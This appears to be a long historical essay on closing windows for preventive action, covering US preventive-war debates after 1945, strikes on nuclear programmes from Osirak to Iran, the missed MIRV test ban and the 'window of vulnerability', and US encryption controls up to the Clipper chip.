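According to Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the idea of attacking the Soviet Union first was widespread among American officers after 1945. They were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think that their country never attacked first.

After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considered what the bomb meant for defence. It concluded in December 1947 that the United States must be ready to take offensive measures before an enemy could do it significant damage. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff put this to President Truman, they bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that he would consider them carefully, and told him that the choice was a political one. They did not argue against the board's conclusion. James Forrestal,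 the Secretary of Defense, explained in a covering letter that the passages would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

Much of this concerned an attack the Soviets might be about to launch, so it was closer to self-defence than to strictly preventive war. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, went further. He had helped write an official report which held that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. In a 1950 interview he recommended a preventive war, and the air force's chief of staff removed him from his post. Shortly before, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, had told an audience in Boston that the country should pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

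Both men spoke out in public about a year after the first Soviet test. The monopoly had already gone.

The United States probably could not have used it anyway. In *Atomic Cowboys*, Battle (2026) calls the country's atomic capability before 1950 a "paper tiger". In 1947 it had only twenty-two bombers able to carry atomic weapons. Under Broiler, a war plan of that year, they were to drop thirty-four bombs on twenty-four cities and repeat the attack if necessary. The planners assumed they would have at least a hundred bombs, but in June 1948 the stockpile was barely fifty. The bombers lacked the range to return from some of the targets, so their crews would have flown one way. The crews might not have found the targets either, because their maps and photographs were out of date.

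The bombs would not have settled the war either. In 1949 a study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not break the population's will to fight and might even strengthen it. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Battle counts 175 Soviet divisions in 1948, plus another 75 from Eastern Europe, against fewer than twenty Western divisions.

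Although the United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, it had no convincing way to win a war with them. Preventive war therefore probably failed the condition that the measure would work, even though the window looks wide open in hindsight.

NSC-68, the government policy paper of April 1950 that urged Truman to rearm, rejected preventive war. It argued that a surprise attack was unlikely to make the Soviet leadership surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile thinks Truman's memoirs make the late 1940s sound more settled than they were, because planners at the time cared more about winning a war than deterring one.

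The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that between 1949 and 1954 many officials saw the American nuclear advantage as a "wasting asset", and that this affected how much risk they were willing to take while it lasted. Dwight Eisenhower's administration did not formally rule out preventive war until the end of 1954.

### How often states attack

Richard Ned Lebow argued in *Windows of opportunity* (1984) that states seldom act on such windows, and the record on nuclear programmes mostly supports him.

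Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, finds that nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons have been attacked more than a dozen times since 1941. Nearly all of these attacks came during wars already under way. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

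Governments have considered such attacks much more often. Fuhrmann describes these five, among others. The last column adds what became of the programme.

| Period | Attack considered | What became of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States on China | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| 1967 | Egypt on Israel | Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons |
| 1970s | Soviet Union on South Africa | South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them |
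| 1982 to 1987 | India on Pakistan | Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 |
| 1994 | United States on North Korea | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

In all five cases the target got the bomb, and none of the five countries has used a nuclear weapon in war. The governments that considered attacking were right that the weapon was coming, but their forecast that its arrival would be intolerable has held up much less well. Sixty years without a disaster could be partly luck, however.

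Governments that held back did so mostly for practical reasons. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa but did not get it. In 1994 the US Secretary of Defense, William Perry, was prepared to risk war with North Korea, but the two governments reached a deal in which the North agreed to freeze its programme.

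*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is a statistical study of the cases from 1941 to 2000. Governments are much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian country's programme than a democracy's. Those that go on to attack have usually fought the target country before. Israel, for example, did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, even though Algeria was hostile and may have wanted a bomb. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two countries had not fought a major war.

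This fits Powell's version of the model better than Fearon's, in which tiny shifts of power can start a war. However, the low count may understate the effect of threatening to attack. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the threat deters some governments from ever starting a programme, and those cases don't appear in the count.

### China, 1963 and 1964

In the clearest case of a missed window, the US government saw a chance to act against China's nuclear programme, examined it and let it pass. John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb intensely, and he thought China's ideology and system of government would make it more aggressive once it had one. His officials considered using Taiwanese saboteurs and even attacking Chinese plants with tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about acting against the programme, but Khrushchev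 showed no interest.

Other officials questioned the premise. A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because the United States would still be vastly stronger and the Chinese would know it. In the model above, p2 would be close to p1. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. They said they would rather let China test, and would reconsider attacking its nuclear plants if the two countries started fighting for some other reason. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

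American officials had therefore seen the window closing, and China's test in 1964 did not surprise them as the Soviet test of 1949 had. But Kennedy misjudged the consequence. China did not become the reckless power he had feared, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing within eight years. Holding back had a downside, since China later helped Pakistan build its bomb, but it is hard to believe that this was worse than a war with China in 1964 would have been.

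During the border crisis of 1969, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities, five years after China's first nuclear test. An attack is still possible after a first test, but it is far more dangerous, and most governments treat it as too late.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful research. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if his country had stood by, Saddam Hussein "would have produced his three, four, five bombs" and Israel would have been lost.

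Begin's deadline for bombing the reactor was the day it started operating. His government said that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982, rejected this claim. Begin's advisers had also disagreed about the urgency, and both Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, and Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, had pressed him to call off the attack.

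As a raid on a building, it succeeded completely, and Israel also benefited when France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But a 2004 policy brief from Pittsburgh's Ridgway Center, quoted on Duck of Minerva, concludes that the raid did not substantially delay the programme and "may have even hastened it".

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion from Iraqi sources. Iraq's leaders had not committed themselves to a weapons programme before the raid. The raid gave them a much stronger reason to want a bomb and prompted them to start a programme, but it also forced them onto a slower and more difficult technical route, because they had to enrich uranium in secret instead of using a reactor.

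Attacks can also drive a programme underground and create "a false sense of security in the outside world", according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. In 1991, for example, the United States bombed Iraq for weeks almost unopposed and still missed some nuclear plants, partly because it did not know they existed.

Kenneth Pollack, a former official of the US National Security Council, defends the raid by arguing that a short delay was enough. Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War came in 1991, and the inspections and sanctions that followed kept it from ever getting one. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later. Pollack also assumes that Iraq would have had a bomb by then if Israel had left Osirak alone. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that the raid started the weapons programme, the Gulf War removed a danger to Israel that the raid had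 helped to create.

The Syrian case is more favourable to the attackers. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought that the air force could do it with "no sweat" but that attacking a country without warning would cause a severe backlash. Israel carried out the strike itself that September. Few governments complained, and Syria bulldozed the site. Like Iraq, Syria had relied on one vulnerable plant. It also depended on a foreign supplier, which made rebuilding much harder.

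### Iran

People have announced deadlines for stopping an Iranian bomb for more than thirty years. In 1992 Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of parliament, said Iran was three to five years from being able to make one. As prime minister in 2012, he said "none of us can afford to wait much longer". That September he told the United Nations Iran could finish the middle stage of enrichment by the following spring or summer. Iran had still not tested a bomb when Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025.

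These warnings were not all simply false alarms. Netanyahu was usually describing what Iran would be able to do, not predicting that it would do it, and sabotage, sanctions and diplomacy all intervened. But because such deadlines can pass without anyone having to admit a mistake, they are poor indicators of when a window is closing.

Two other indicators were more precise. One was breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It excludes the work of turning the uranium into a weapon. A shorter breakout time leaves other countries less time to notice the attempt and respond. American officials put Iran's breakout time at two or three months in 2013. The 2015 nuclear agreement lengthened it to about a year, because Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and dismantled many of its centrifuges. After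 the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually expanded its enrichment again, and by 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

Around 2012 Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity", in which so much of its enrichment work would be inside a mountain near Qom that Israel could no longer stop the programme from the air. Israel's window to attack could close while Iran was still years from a bomb. The window was specific to Israel, since the United States had much heavier bombs.

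In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps argued that an Israeli or American strike on Iran was less likely than the press implied, mainly because Iran had never fought a war with either country. They also doubted that a strike would work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, perhaps including some still undiscovered, and had the trained people to rebuild whatever it lost.

Their forecast held for thirteen years. By June 2025 the condition they had found missing was in place, because Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in April and October 2024. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. On 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites and used its largest bunker-busting bombs on the plant near Qom. Barak had been roughly right about what Israel could do alone, but the United States could still attack the plant after his deadline had passed.

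The strikes heavily damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also left outsiders knowing far less about its uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had been measuring Iran's declared stock, estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, when the attack began. In the months after the strikes, the inspectors could not confirm where that material was. This left less evidence for judging how close Iran was to a bomb, and Debs and Monteiro expect a state to attack without proof under such conditions.

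## Multiple-warhead missiles and the feared Soviet first strike, 1968 to 1983

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union may have had a chance to stop the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) by agreeing not to test it. MIRVs let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. American officials and members of Congress warned that the chance would disappear once testing was complete, and they were largely right. About ten years later, other Americans warned that Soviet MIRVs would soon be able to destroy nearly all American land-based missiles. Soviet records now show that this second warning was badly wrong.

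### Why the tests set the deadline

Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965, partly to get past Soviet anti-ballistic-missile (ABM) defences. MIRVs were also cheap, because they let the United States double or triple its warheads without digging new silos, the underground launchers that protect missiles. It had stopped building at 1,054 intercontinental missiles.

But MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that aims two warheads at each enemy silo uses up two missiles for each one it destroys. If every missile carries ten, a single missile can attack five silos and perhaps destroy fifty warheads.

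Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Verifying a ban on deploying MIRVs would therefore have required inspectors to look inside the missiles, which the Soviet Union refused to allow. Flight tests are much harder to hide. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum, Spiers (1970) recommended checking a ban by watching for tests. He wanted to prohibit tests of every kind of multiple warhead and to confine other missile tests to agreed ranges, with advance notice.

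A test ban can only stop a country that still needs to test, so officials could work out from the test schedule when the window would close. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) reports that the United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missile by June 1969 and planned twenty-one more in the next twelve months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 August 1968 | First American MIRV test |
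| 17 November 1969 | Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open in Helsinki |
| April 1970 | Senate votes for a mutual freeze; both sides present MIRV proposals in Vienna |
| Summer 1970 | United States completes its tests |
| 1970 to 1972 | First American deployment |
| May 1972 | First SALT agreement, with no limit on MIRVs |
| Summer 1973 | First Soviet MIRV tests |
| 1974 | First Soviet deployment |

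The date of the first American deployment is uncertain. Potter (1977) implies about 1970, while Kieninger gives 1971 or 1972. The talks could have started a year earlier, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 ended Johnson's plans for them.

### The warnings, and why Nixon went on

In March 1969 Carl Kaysen, a former White House adviser, told a Senate committee that failing to ban MIRVs and ABMs would lead to a more dangerous arms race. In April Senator Edward Brooke asked President Nixon for a moratorium on testing. In June, forty-five members of Congress warned that the "nuclear genie" would be out of the bottle once the United States had finished testing MIRVs and begun to deploy ABMs on a large scale.

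The most persistent critic was Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Nixon and led the SALT delegation. He proposed "Stop Where We Are", a plan that would have frozen the number of missiles and banned MIRVs and ABMs. He warned that when an agreement leaves some weapons uncontrolled, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency calculated in 1969 that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of 400 large missiles, or 3,200 in all. The forecast was good, since the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 warheads on almost 500 missiles by 1978 or 1979.

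The Senate backed a freeze by 72 votes to 6 in April 1970, in a resolution that only advised the president. The Congressional Record (1970) describes the resolution as a Republican proposal, supported by the Democratic leadership, for both countries to stop testing and deploying new strategic weapons.

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep the American lead in missile technology. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary. Kissinger told Nixon that a moratorium would limit the president's options in the coming talks.

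Kissinger gave a fuller defence in 1983 in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time. He pointed out that Johnson had made the original decision to proceed. He wrote that MIRVs were, during the Vietnam War, the only funded offensive programme that could counter the growth of the Soviet missile force. The administration had also doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future, and the Soviets had ignored its hints about a ban.

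The last of these reasons is weak. Kieninger shows that Nixon forbade his delegation in Helsinki to raise MIRVs or to explore what the Soviets thought about them. The Soviet delegates did not raise the subject either, but Smith suspected they were waiting for Congress and the public to force the Americans to do it.

### Could there have been a ban?

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a MIRV ban at Vienna in April 1970, and each left out the activity it most wanted to continue. The Americans offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, and they insisted on inspectors. The Soviets offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, and they rejected inspectors.

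Under the American terms, the United States could have kept stockpiling MIRVs, which it had already tested, while the Soviet Union could not have tested any. The Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union perfect its own MIRVs, and the Americans could not have checked whether it was secretly deploying them.

The obvious compromise was to ban all three activities and rely on watching for tests. A member of the American delegation told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that his team asked to add a production ban to its proposal and the White House refused. He also said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even though it would have left the United States ahead. Nixon's advisory committee on arms control later noted, in a paper held by the National Security Archive, that the United States had never proposed a test ban without inspectors.

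The administration blamed the Soviets. Its *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) said the Americans had wanted to limit testing and deployment, which were easiest to verify, while the Soviets had wanted to limit production and deployment, which were "essentially unverifiable". This account is inconsistent because it puts deployment in both categories. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger included inspectors in the offer so that Moscow would reject it.

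This shows that the White House did not want a ban, but not that the Soviet Union would have accepted one. Moscow had rejected a freeze in 1964, when it was behind, and Spiers thought it might do so again. It also had its own MIRV programme to protect. It began developing its first three MIRV missiles in 1969 and 1970, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). The leadership chose them after an internal fight so bitter that participants called it the "small civil war". The evidence that Moscow would have accepted a ban is one delegate's memory of what Soviet officials thought their superiors would do, so a ban was possible but is hard to call likely.

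Any chance there was of a test ban shrank as American testing went on. Kieninger thinks Moscow would no longer have accepted a ban after the summer of 1970. The Americans could still have verified one for another three years, since the Soviets had not yet tested. So the window closed because the American testing programme, which the United States could have paused at any time, gave the Soviets less and less reason to agree.

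Kissinger soon tried to limit Soviet MIRVs. In March 1973 he told a colleague that without limits "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". In May, before the Soviet Union had tested any MIRVs, he asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, not to test them on land-based missiles, although the United States had already deployed its own. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger said privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

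In November 1974 Brezhnev and Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 launchers with MIRVs. Potter still called it a "myth" in 1977 that the time for a verifiable ban had passed. His view had some merit, because in 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, with inspections, though it never took effect. By 1993 the two countries had kept thousands of these warheads for about twenty years.

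### Two warheads for every silo

As the Soviet Union deployed its MIRVs, Paul Nitze and others began to argue that American land-based missiles would not survive a surprise attack. Nitze had represented the Defense Department in the SALT delegation. In 1976 the US government appointed a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, to challenge its intelligence estimates. The panel concluded that Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first and win.

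By 1981 the danger was known as the "window of vulnerability". Time's *Closing a Window, Slowly* explained it as the idea that Soviet missiles were becoming larger and more accurate, and would soon expose the American land-based force to a first strike. "Window" here means the Soviet Union's opportunity to attack or threaten. Those who gave the warning expected it to open in the early 1980s and last until new American missiles arrived later in the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* reports that Kissinger predicted five to seven dangerous years. The implied deadline for protecting American missiles was the point at which the Soviets could destroy them.

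Podvig quotes a common version of the claim, that the Soviets could destroy about 90 per cent of the American force with only 210 of their 1,400 missiles. The largest Soviet missile carried ten warheads, so 210 of them carried 2,100, or two for each of roughly 1,050 American silos. This part of the forecast was sound, and by 1983 the Soviet Union had 278 missiles of this type.

The next step is to work out how often two warheads would destroy a silo. Analysts measure accuracy as the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. Call this r, and let R be the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance that a working warhead destroys its target is

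p = 1 − 0.5^((R/r)²)

Some warheads never arrive. Podvig assumes that 85 per cent do, so the chance that at least one of two succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.85p)²

The results below for 1,050 silos assume an R of about 335 metres, chosen here so that the best American estimate of Soviet accuracy gives 90 per cent.

| Accuracy (r) | Whose figure | One working warhead succeeds | Silos destroyed by two warheads each | Silos left |
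|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 metres | American estimate, most accurate | 80% | 90% | About 110 |
| 280 metres | American estimate, least accurate | 63% | 78% | About 230 |
| 370 metres | Soviet records | 43% | 60% | About 420 |

The first two rows are close to the 1981 American intelligence estimate, which was that such an attack would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos if launched that year and about 90 per cent by the middle of the decade. The third row uses the accuracy that Podvig found for the ten-warhead missile in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defence official. The 150-metre difference in accuracy nearly quadruples the number of surviving silos.

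The calculation also favors the attacker by assuming that the two warheads fail independently and that the first explosion does not wreck the second warhead on its way in. Nobody had ever tested these assumptions by launching hundreds of missiles at once.

### How the estimates went wrong

In 1974 American analysts thought the first Soviet MIRV missiles had an accuracy of 470 metres at best. After Team B's criticism they changed their estimate to about 400 metres. The true figure was 650 to 700 metres.

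The more serious mistake came in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the same missiles. The analysts had been expecting a new generation in the early 1980s with an accuracy of about 280 metres. They apparently mistook the improved missiles for this new generation and estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners put the real figure at 350 to 400 metres. The Soviet Union decided to develop missiles accurate to 220 metres only in 1983, and first deployed them in 1988. In 1985 American intelligence revised its figure for one of the improved missiles from about 220 metres to about 390.

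Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had reported in 1981. The window of vulnerability therefore opened, if it opened at all, in the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Podvig also writes that the Soviet force was never able to destroy most of the Minuteman force, but this goes too far, because the capability reported in 1981 was already enough to destroy 75 to 80 per cent of it.

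Kissinger's doubts about Soviet accuracy in 1969 therefore held up for much longer than the warnings of the late 1970s.

The two warnings relied on very different kinds of indicator. American officials could count the MIRV tests that remained, and Soviet observers could watch them. Analysts had to calculate the date when the silos would become vulnerable from uncertain estimates of accuracy, reliability and silo strength. A modest error in the accuracy estimate moved that date by about ten years. The analysts could not look up the right figure, but they could have shown how much the date depended on it.

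### Submarines and bombers

The calculation also left out most of the American nuclear force. In 1983 American land-based missiles carried about 2,150 warheads and submarine missiles about 5,000. The United States also had some 330 bombers. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that submarines and bombers alone could destroy "more than 70 percent of the Soviet economic value".

Those who believed in the window of vulnerability replied that submarine missiles were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, so a president who had lost his land-based missiles could retaliate quickly only against cities and other soft targets. The Soviet Union would still have well over a thousand missiles with which to destroy American cities in return, so they argued that the president might not retaliate at all. But Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country's survival on the president holding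 back after some two thousand nuclear explosions on American soil.

In January 1983 President Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general, to review the land-based missile force. The report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted the mistaken estimate and said the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos. It still rejected the alarm about a first strike, because an attacker would also have to deal with the bombers.

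The argument is that a large part of the American force would escape a Soviet first strike, because missiles fired from submarines near the coast would reach the bomber bases well before missiles fired from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If the Soviets launched everything at once, the submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before the other missiles hit the silos, and the United States could use that time to launch its land-based missiles. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, the launches from the Soviet Union would give most of the bombers on alert time to take off.

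This depends on a president giving the order within minutes, through communications that might be failing. The commission evidently saw the difficulty, since it made better communications its first priority. It also expected more accurate missiles to make silos unsafe eventually, perhaps by the end of the century. For the long term it recommended a small missile with one warhead, so that one attacking warhead could never destroy several American ones. This was meant to undo the effect of MIRVs, thirteen years after the United States finished testing them.

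The commission was not neutral. Reagan wanted somewhere to put the MX, a large new missile with MIRVs, and the commission recommended placing 100 of them in existing Minuteman silos. According to an article from the Belfer Center, its main aim was a political compromise on the MX, not a technical cure for vulnerability. The commission could not easily have recommended these silos while insisting that they were about to be destroyed. But its reasoning about bombers and timing does not depend on its motives, and anyone could have made the same argument in 1978.

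### Fear as a bargaining problem

Some defenders of the warnings did not think a Soviet attack was likely, but they worried that if both sides believed the Soviet Union had an advantage, Moscow would take more risks and Washington would give way more easily. Donald Rumsfeld, as Secretary of Defense, warned that the Soviets might gain "peacetime and crisis leverage". The commission took a similar view and wanted the MX partly to demonstrate American resolve. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), Kissinger suggested in 1974 that nuclear superiority was meaningless, but by 1979 he thought that American superiority had been valuable and that a coming Soviet advantage was worrying.

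Beliefs about the nuclear balance can affect a negotiation, but the people who gave the warning were also spreading the belief, which weakens this defence. Soviet planners knew roughly how accurate their own missiles were and had much less reason than the Americans to think a first strike would work. If the danger was that Americans would lose their nerve, publicising a mistaken calculation made it worse.

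The Soviets also feared a first strike. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recall studying satellite photographs of American silos, which looked poorly protected and close together. They concluded that the United States must mean to fire these missiles first, since so few would survive an attack. The same silos made American strategists worry about a Soviet first strike.

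Scholars still disagree about whether a nuclear advantage gives a government any bargaining power. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in a 2018 book that it does. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reply that leaders in nuclear crises, including the Cuban crisis of 1962, found superiority irrelevant or even dangerous. If Preble and Ruiz are right, the Soviet Union would have gained little from the window of vulnerability even if the American estimates had been correct.

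## Encryption policy in the United States, 1976 to 2000

From the early 1950s until about 1970, the National Security Agency (NSA) had little American competition in the study of codes. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of lectures for the agency's newer staff, calls this position a "near-monopoly". The agency intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and both jobs are easier when outsiders know little about codes. In the decades after 1970, it tried to slow the spread of strong encryption to everyone else. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread, so a fair test of their controls is to weigh the time gained against the drawbacks.

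### What public-key encryption changed

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Before 1976 the sender and the receiver generally needed the same key, so they first had to exchange it safely, often by courier. Governments and banks could arrange this, but two strangers could hardly do so.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a scheme in which each user has two keys, one published and one secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can unscramble it. The following year, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working system, RSA.

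A toy version of RSA starts with two prime numbers, 3 and 11. The receiver publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message "4", the sender raises 4 to the power 3, divides the result by 33 and transmits the remainder, which is 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The 7 is the secret key, and anyone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can work it out. Real systems use primes so large that nobody can recover them from their product in a practical amount of time.

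The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that public-key cryptography removes the expense of couriers and lets people communicate securely without prior contact. This was a problem for the NSA, which relied on many foreigners using weak encryption or none. The agency couldn't classify the idea because its inventors worked at universities and had already published it. British government mathematicians had found much the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but this delayed their spread very little.

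### Pressure on researchers

The NSA first asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding research on cryptography, without success, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the think tank RAND. Export law could also restrict research, because explaining an encryption method to a foreigner could count as exporting a weapon. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a warning that a symposium on cryptography might break the law. Press coverage of the warning portrayed the NSA as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings.

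The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then argued the agency's case in public, which it had not done before. In 1979 the agency began talks with universities through the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education. In 1981 a study group set up by the council proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them.

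Vermeer counts this as an early success, because academics accepted that the agency had a legitimate interest and the agency accepted limits on it. Boak was less hopeful at the time, telling his colleagues that the government's leverage over academics was "rather limited". A law restricted research on atomic weapons, but the public saw no comparable danger in mathematics. The government funded nearly all serious open research on cryptography, but the officials who awarded the grants mostly came from universities and sympathised with the researchers.

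Voluntary review probably gained the NSA little, since RSA was already in print. If the agency ever had a chance to keep public-key encryption secret, it lost that chance before Inman's talks began. It still had time to try to keep strong encryption out of the products that people bought. The government had published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a conventional cipher that any company could use, in January 1977, but Boak noted four years later that there had been "no rush" to buy equipment in quantity.

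### Encryption as a munition

American law listed encryption products as munitions, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, without exception until 1983. In 1991 COCOM, through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, decided to lift controls on mass-market encryption software. *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops 2005) records that most members followed but the United States kept its own rules.

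In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed that companies could easily export mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. The National Research Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit, found none, and suspected a political compromise.

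In January 1996, a student at MIT used an $83,000 graphics computer to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The table shows how long this machine, at 830,000 keys a second, would have needed to test every possible key.

| Key length | Use | Time to test every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Mass-market software for export | 15 days |
| 56 bits | DES | About 2,750 years |
| 80 bits | The government's Clipper chip | About 46 billion years |

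In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a special-purpose machine that did far better, finding a DES key in under three days.

### "The costs of waiting"

Declassified papers from the early 1990s show that officials decided they had to act soon. A clause in a 1991 Senate bill urged companies to make sure that the government could obtain the plain text of communications. The Senate dropped the clause that summer, but it still prompted a programmer named Philip Zimmermann to give away PGP, a program that brought public-key encryption to ordinary email.

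In December 1991 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, sent President George H. W. Bush a secret memorandum, mainly about telephone tapping. *Bush administration DT/Clipper strategy* (Gillogly, 1996) transcribes the memorandum, which had since been released. Digital exchanges mixed thousands of conversations on one line, so a tap on the line no longer isolated a single conversation. The Justice Department argued that the loss of access and the expense of regaining it were "growing rapidly" while the government waited.

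Bush approved a plan to immediately seek a law on telephone tapping and to deal with encryption about a year later. Scowcroft wrote that success with telephones would provide "a beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix".

The government had little evidence that new technology was already hampering surveillance. *New Docs Reveal NSA Role in Telephony Proposal* (Banisar, 1993) reports that the FBI's field offices had found no such cases. Officials were acting on a forecast, which is normal in pre-emptive governance. The plan worked for telephones, since Congress passed a law in 1994 that required phone companies to build in a way to tap digital lines. There were few phone companies, and all of them already answered to regulators.

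A telephone accessory from AT&T brought encryption to the top of the agenda. AT&T finished testing it in mid-1992, and William Sessions, the director of the FBI, described it to the White House in February 1993. In *Clipper Encryption*, Sessions (1993) explained that the device used DES, worked with any wired telephone and cost about $1,000, half the price of the secure telephones that the government usually bought. AT&T expected to have made 10,000 by April. This was far from a mass market, but the FBI took the device as a sign that cheap, simple and secure products were coming.

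A second briefing by Sessions (1993), *Encryption*, followed ten days later. The FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department wrote it together. They expected encryption use to "increase markedly in the near future" as people moved to digital and wireless telephones, and noted that software publishers could add encryption to their programs at almost no cost.

### The Clipper chip

The NSA responded with the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls more strongly than DES but let the government listen. At the start of each call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted this key with its own permanent key and sent the result over the line with its identification number. The government would keep a copy of every chip's permanent key, split between two custodians. An investigator with a court order could collect both halves, recover the temporary key and listen to the conversation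 as it happened.

The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993 as a voluntary scheme. AT&T agreed to use it, and the FBI's papers describe a plan for the government to buy 9,000 modified devices for about $9 million. The administration hoped that government orders and strong encryption would make Clipper the usual choice.

The agencies had already identified this plan's weakness. In his second February briefing, Sessions told the White House that technical solutions would work only if "all encryption products" included them, and that this would require legislation. In May 1994 a senior Justice Department official, Jo Ann Harris, told a Senate committee that the administration had "absolutely no intention" of making any kind of encryption compulsory. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in a statement that McCullagh (1997) circulated, treated the contrast as proof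 of a hidden aim. The contrast falls short of proof, because the briefing was advice from three agencies and the administration may not have accepted it. But if the agencies were right, a voluntary scheme could not work.

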